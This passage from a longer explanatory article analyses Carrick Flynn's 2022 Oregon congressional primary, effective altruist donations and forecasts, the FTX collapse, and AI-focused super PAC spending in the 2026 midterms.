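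A podcast interview did him more damage. Flynn said in it that part of him still felt "indignant or angry" about city people who had destroyed livelihoods for the sake of an owl that "looks like other owls". He was referring to the northern spotted owl, which lives in old-growth forest and whose federal protections restricted logging in towns like Vernonia in the 1990s. He also said he was emotionally sympathetic to Timber Unity, a group formed to oppose climate legislation in Oregon that had since become broadly supportive of Donald Trump.

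Five environmental and farmworker groups said that the remarks had left them "stunned and deeply saddened". Cama (2022) reported in *Ore. Democrat slams spotted owl protections, rakes in cash* that the National Wildlife Federation Action Fund, which had endorsed Flynn, cancelled a planned purchase of television ads for him. An anonymous source described the cancellation, and the fund would not confirm that it had planned the ads. It kept its endorsement but deleted a tweet announcing it.

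The campaign gave several answers. Balwit said Flynn condemned Timber Unity's politics and had been talking about what happens to a town when its main industry collapses. A spokesman told NPR that Flynn had misspoken. Flynn told Willamette Week that he had not said what people claimed, and urged readers to listen to the podcast. His concern for timber towns was reasonable, and he said governments should cushion such changes by helping people find new work. But the quotations support his critics' account of what he said. James Moore, a political scientist at Pacific University, thought the comments might have suited a rural timber district but would alienate voters in Portland's suburbs.

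### The last week and the result

Protect Our Future began attacking Salinas on 11 May, six days before the primary. It spent $935,705 in four days, more than half of it on television and the rest mainly on digital advertising and mail. She was the only candidate the PAC spent money to defeat. Its spokesman later told FactCheck.org that the PAC used its money in whatever way it believed would help its preferred candidates win. The attacks came late for an election by mail, since many voters already had their ballots.

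Both sides had expected a closer race. Salinas's polling in May showed her four points ahead, and not long before, Willamette Week's reporters had told Flynn that he appeared to be leading. Salinas won with 26,101 votes, or 36.8%. Flynn came second with 13,052, or 18.4%, and Reynolds third with 11.2%. Monahan reports in *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million in Spending* that Flynn conceded shortly before 10 pm and volunteered to knock on doors for Salinas.

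Outside groups spent about $938 promoting Flynn for every vote he received, or $1,009 including the attacks on Salinas. The figure for Salinas, counting spending by BOLD PAC and the LCV Victory Fund, was $47.

In November, Salinas beat Republican Mike Erickson 50.1% to 47.7%, a margin of 7,210 votes. In the general election, House Majority PAC spent another $1.5 million on the district, more than it had spent on Flynn, and Protect Our Future spent nothing. Bankman-Fried had largely withdrawn from the midterms by then, and national Democrats had to pay for races where they had expected his help.

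### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the general election. Bankman-Fried had given about $38 million to candidates and political committees in 2021 and 2022, most of it to Protect Our Future, according to Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC*.

Prosecutors accused Sam Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars that customers had deposited with FTX and spending some of it on political donations. A federal jury in New York convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The following March a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and he appealed. Prosecutors had dropped a separate charge of breaking campaign finance law because the Bahamas, where he lived, had not agreed to extradite him on it. Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who had given Protect Our Future $1 million, pleaded guilty to fraud and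 to a conspiracy over illegal political donations. The fraud had begun well before 2022, so FTX's customers probably paid for at least part of the advertising for Flynn without knowing it.

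## What did the campaign show about effective altruists seeking office?

In early February 2022, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked with Flynn at Oxford, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to donate to the campaign. He wrote in a personal capacity and described Flynn as a close friend. Readers responded within a day. In *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, Stein-Perlman (2022) estimated that individual effective altruists gave about $900,000, which would be most of the $1.15 million the campaign raised.

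### The arithmetic of a donation

Snyder-Beattie valued early donations by the time they would save Flynn. The campaign wanted $1 million for the primary, and he assumed it would eventually raise that much, but only after Flynn had spent long days asking for money by phone. He estimated that if donors gave the money at once, Flynn would gain at least 250 hours, which would raise his chance of winning by at least 2 percentage points. At that rate, a certain victory would cost $50 million, so giving made sense to anyone who thought a victory would do more good than $50 million of donations. One donor giving the $2,900 limit for the primary would raise Flynn's chance by about 1 in 17,000.

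He thought this bar was easy to clear, because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, 100,000 times as much. That comparison makes the case look stronger than it is, since a representative has one of 435 votes in one of two chambers. He also made a more specific estimate. If having Flynn in Congress created a 1 in 500 chance of eventually passing something as valuable as the White House's $65 billion pandemic plan, the expected spending would be $65 billion divided by 500, or $130 million. Expected spending here means the average result if the same gamble could be repeated many times.

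Snyder-Beattie acknowledged in a footnote that the last billion dollars of such a plan would do less good than the first, but said he would still prefer the gamble to a guaranteed $10 million. So if a dollar of pandemic funding does as much good as a dollar of donations, the plan added between $10 million and $130 million to the value of a victory. The $50 million bar falls inside that range, so the pandemic plan might not have justified the donations by itself. The 1 in 500 figure was also only an illustration, and at 1 in 5,000 the plan would have added at most $13 million.

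The effect of money on the result was uncertain too. Stein-Perlman guessed after the primary that an extra dollar had bought about a 1 in 500 million chance of changing the outcome, or $5 million for each percentage point of probability. Snyder-Beattie's figure was $500,000 per point. The estimates differ partly because Stein-Perlman was describing a race already full of super PAC money. Aaron Gertler, a former moderator of the forum, had donated before Protect Our Future joined in, and said he might not have if he had known a PAC would spend millions.

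Research on American primaries gave some support to the donors' approach. The political scientist Adam Bonica found in 2017 that early fundraising strongly predicted who would win contested primaries. Candidates who start with little money often drop out within 90 days, and professional political organisations tend to back those who start well. But donors also prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so some of the effect may run the other way. One forum member estimated from Bonica's chart that a candidate with about 90% of the money, as Flynn had, should win roughly 85% of the time. That calculation counted super PAC spending as if Flynn had raised it. According to a reply by David Manheim, Flynn's own campaign had raised just under $1 million by the end of April and Salinas's about $600,000.

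Effective altruists made a more careful estimate for a 2026 primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, was running. *Epistemic spot check*, a review of a model by Eric Neyman, lists the inputs. A vote costs $300 to win, about 90,000 people vote, and the final margin could be anything from 0 to 30 points. Bores has a 2 in 3 chance of finishing in the top two and, if he does, an even chance of being the trailing candidate. Early money counts double, and the model reduces the effect of spending by 10% because opponents may respond by spending more. Shifting the margin by one point therefore takes 900 votes, or $270,000, and adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of winning, so each percentage point of that chance costs about $135,000.

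The reviewer saw only a 50% chance that the true cost of a vote lay between $36,000 and $380,000. Snyder-Beattie's figure of $500,000 was cautious by this standard. His case was weaker on the value of a victory, which Neyman's model did not estimate.

### The forecasts

In February, Stein-Perlman, who followed elections closely, expected Flynn to get about 10% of the vote and put his chance of winning at about 5%, unless the campaign knew something the public did not. Other commenters put his chance at at least 20%, about 40%, or between 30% and 50%. Seven people entered forecasts in an online tool, and these ranged from 32% to 44%.

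Flynn's defeat is weak evidence about who had judged his chances correctly. Someone who gave him a 5% chance of winning put the chance of a loss at 95%, and someone who gave him 40% put it at 60%, so the loss favours the sceptic by only about 1.6 to 1. Flynn's 18.4% of the vote was well above Stein-Perlman's guess, but that guess was made before Protect Our Future had spent $10 million.

Supporters made a clearer mistake near the end. With a week left to return ballots, *Why helping the Flynn campaign is especially useful* called the race "quite tight" because a poll had Salinas at 18% and Flynn at 14%. Others pointed to PredictIt, a betting market that gave each of them about a 50% chance of winning. Daniel Eth, a supporter who had donated the maximum, argued in *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid* (2022) that these figures more likely showed an uncertain race than a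 close one. Two-thirds of the voters in the poll chose neither candidate. An uncertain race can still end with a wide margin, in which case a few hundred extra votes make no difference.

### The dispute over honest discussion

Oliver Habryka, who ran the related forum LessWrong, wrote that Snyder-Beattie's appeal read like a marketing piece and that he did not trust it. He thought community leaders would severely punish anyone who criticised Flynn, so readers should expect negative evidence to be missing. He also complained that the appeal put Flynn's childhood poverty next to Snyder-Beattie's experience of working with him, although only the second was evidence of fitness for office. He wanted endorsements to separate whether a candidate was good by the movement's standards from whether they were good by everyone else's.

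Habryka was reacting partly to the most popular comment, in which Ryan Carey warned that local media could pick up anything people wrote and advised them to think twice before posting. Carey replied that he was asking only for basic political sensitivity and that people could dispute the claims about Flynn. After a private exchange, Habryka accepted that he had read the comment too strongly. Carey was right that the press might pick up what people wrote, since The Hill quoted the appeal in April.

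Habryka doubted, among other claims, that Flynn had potentially saved thousands of lives in India by clearing an obstacle to a vaccination programme. Snyder-Beattie conceded that he had not scrutinised the claim thoroughly. They then looked at background documents together, and Snyder-Beattie reported that they both found the claim sufficiently supported. This was a good response to criticism, but his update gave only their conclusion, without explaining what Flynn had done.

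Gertler thought Habryka was wrong about punishment and did not expect anyone with solid arguments to lose much reputation, but he agreed that readers let weak praise pass more easily than weak criticism. Stein-Perlman had seen readers vote down reasonable sceptical comments and vote up poor arguments in Flynn's favour, and pointed out that fear of punishment can silence people even if nobody would punish them. There is some evidence that fear did silence people. One person later said they had kept quiet partly to avoid angering other commenters, and a donor who had given the maximum and phoned voters for Flynn agreed that the forum had filtered out negative evidence.

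Stein-Perlman thought that donating had been reasonable but that most donors had no good grounds for believing it would affect the result. Manheim answered that Snyder-Beattie had published an estimate and that people with political expertise had advised the campaign's supporters. He also questioned the demand for a reasonable chance of success, because many effective altruists accept frequent failures in return for an occasional large success. That answers the complaint about long odds, but critics needed to feel free to speak for readers to learn whether the odds were 1 in 20 or 1 in 3.

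### Why Flynn lost

Eth blamed Flynn's loss on his weak local connections, his recent return to Oregon and his lack of practice at talking like a politician, which led to damaging misstatements. He argued that a candidate could avoid nearly all of these problems by preparing years ahead, ideally by holding local office first. He guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to their local communities and practised the necessary skills.

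He considered the cryptocurrency link a liability and the link to effective altruism harmless. Flynn was a vegan who had worked in six poorer countries and written about superintelligent machines with Nick Bostrom, and his opponents did not use any of this against him. But they could attack his support from a crypto billionaire, so they had no reason to explain a philosophical movement to voters. The absence of attacks on effective altruism in Oregon is therefore poor evidence about a race without a crypto billionaire.

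Carol Greenough, a local Democratic organiser whose group had hosted a candidates' event with Flynn, replied that the discussion lacked "basic awareness of what the campaign looked like on the ground". She called him an enigma to voters, even though as many as three advertisements for him ran in an hour of television. People asked her what he had done to direct a billion dollars to health programmes or to save thousands of lives, as his website claimed. These were among the achievements that had impressed donors on the forum. Greenough also found fewer than 10 contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, against more than 750 to Salinas. Both counts may be low because campaigns need not name donors who give $200 or less, but that would not explain such a large gap.

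She thought the donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by approaching Salinas, and recommended committee chairs in particular, because they control what a legislature discusses. Max Daniel, another forum member, doubted that spending the money on Salinas would have had the same expected effect. A legislator persuaded to support an issue may drop it when something more urgent comes up, while Flynn had promised to assign a full-time staff member to pandemic preparedness.

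The journalist Matthew Yglesias put more weight on bad luck. BOLD PAC wanted to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House, and he believed that Salinas was its only good opportunity that year. He argued that the money spent on Flynn might have drawn no response if Flynn had faced a different opponent. A commenter called _pk replied that BOLD PAC first spent on 21 April, more than a week after House Majority PAC had started advertising for Flynn, and was probably responding to those ads. The dates fit that account better, though BOLD PAC may have planned its spending earlier. If _pk was right, some of the money spent on Flynn helped Salinas by prompting her allies to spend, an effect that Snyder-Beattie's estimate left out.

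Protect Our Future's late attacks on Salinas troubled some of Flynn's supporters. Lukas Finnveden traced the sources of an advertisement that called her a drug company lobbyist. The article cited in the advertisement described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions and left-leaning groups. The best basis he could find for the charge was that one of her 11 clients in 2014 was a pharmaceutical company, which later gave her $250. He judged the advertisement "very misleading". Greenough wrote in a later appeal, *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6*, that Salinas's supporters had needed to donate heavily to answer the advertising, and that she now faced a wealthy Republican in a tight race.

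These explanations are hard to separate because Flynn was at once inexperienced, newly returned, little known and backed by a crypto billionaire. Eth compared him with the other candidates Bankman-Fried supported, who had more political experience and mostly won or seemed likely to, even though their opponents made the same accusations about crypto. He concluded that experience had protected them. But they had each received at most about $2 million, a fifth of what Protect Our Future spent on Flynn, and voters may tolerate a modest amount of outside money better than a large one. The race showed that a very large advertising budget is not enough to win an open primary, but it can't show whether Flynn would have done better with a smaller one.

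Eth thought the lessons might be worth more than the campaign had cost. Another commenter replied that ten minutes of searching for tips on running for Congress had turned up most of them. Klee was sympathetic to the movement but wrote in *How to win an election* that it had "spectacularly fumbled its first foray into electoral politics". The campaign's staff no doubt learned things no guide could have told them, such as how many volunteers would turn up. But the advice to have local ties and a voting record was familiar, and an experienced Democratic strategist could have given it for much less money.

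### Should effective altruists hold office at all?

Most of the discussion was about how to win next time, but *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* (2022) argued that winning would have achieved little and that trying again would do harm. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House that November, and a new member of the minority party has little influence. Even if the House had supported the pandemic plan, the Senate could have blocked it. Of 101 new representatives in the previous Congress, only 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. That count leaves out members who get their ideas into other people's bills, but it suggests that the 1 in 500 estimate was optimistic.

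The essay's larger objection was to partisanship. Only about 3% of effective altruists identified as right-wing, and nearly all effective altruists lived in places where only a Democrat could win, so those who ran for office would become a faction of the Democratic Party. The movement would then find it harder to recruit Republicans and work with Republican legislators, and rival candidates would have a reason to attack it. Those elected would also have to vote on every issue, including many on which effective altruism has no position.

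The alternative was to "pull the rope sideways", an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. American parties fight over a few familiar issues, such as taxes and abortion. Someone who pushes policy in a direction neither party cares about meets little resistance. Pandemic preparedness and AI safety seemed to fit that description in 2022, so the essay recommended persuading existing officials or joining congressional staffs.

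Supporters of running replied that members of Congress control an enormous government and that very few of them care about these risks. They argued that persuasion works less well if nobody in office is willing to use political capital on the issue. The essay opposed an organised effort to elect many effective altruists, but it accepted that individuals might run or work on campaigns. A reader added that the argument was about the United States and might not hold elsewhere.

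### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 the parties no longer ignored AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, including $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker's total of $79 million. The largest network on the safety side was Public First, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

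Effective altruists helped with some of this, but the $44.4 million was not all the movement's money, since Gage's figure includes groups funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Neyman labelled *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* as his own view rather than the community's.

Jeff Kaufman, who had donated to Flynn, compared him with Bores in *Coming around to political donations* (2026). He wrote that Flynn had lost "not for lack of funding" and that the main lesson was to check early whether a candidate appealed to voters. Kaufman donated to Bores because he had already won local elections. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. According to Stan, Public First had spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts total PAC spending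 for Bores at $19.3 million and the result at 39.1% to 35%. Previous office was evidently not enough to win either, though a four-point loss is consistent with Eth's view that it helps. Smith, a volunteer for Bores, had warned before the vote that people would read too much into a single win or loss.

In November, the Democrats Public First supported did well, while the Republicans it supported mostly did badly. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. All 11 candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups hostile to the AI industry, lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also consider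 it unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

Win rates can mislead in ordinary years too. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Still, crypto money was not always a handicap. The industry's super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners, several of them Democrats.

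The fear that campaigning would make AI safety a Democratic cause partly came true. Public First tried to prevent this by funding both parties through separate arms, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, so its new allies in Congress were mainly Democrats. That may reflect the national swing more than anything the donors did.

The movement also came under attack, as the 2022 essay had predicted, but for a different reason. In September 2026 the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before those worries led to regulation. Officials would have had that motive even if no effective altruist had run for office. Gyauch-Lewis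 (2026) criticized the movement from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced it because it justified an oligarchy.

Eth's claim that the label does a candidate no harm is therefore much harder to rely on now than in 2022, when few voters had heard of effective altruism. But it is not clear that the attacks worked. Nolan and Forlini cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and report that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began.

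In 2022, a forum member objected that Flynn's supporters hardly considered what Salinas would do in office, and so could not say how much they would gain by defeating her. The same complaint applied in New York, where Bores's supporters spent millions of dollars to beat Lasher, who shared at least some of their aims. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading his victory as a simple success for the industry's money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.
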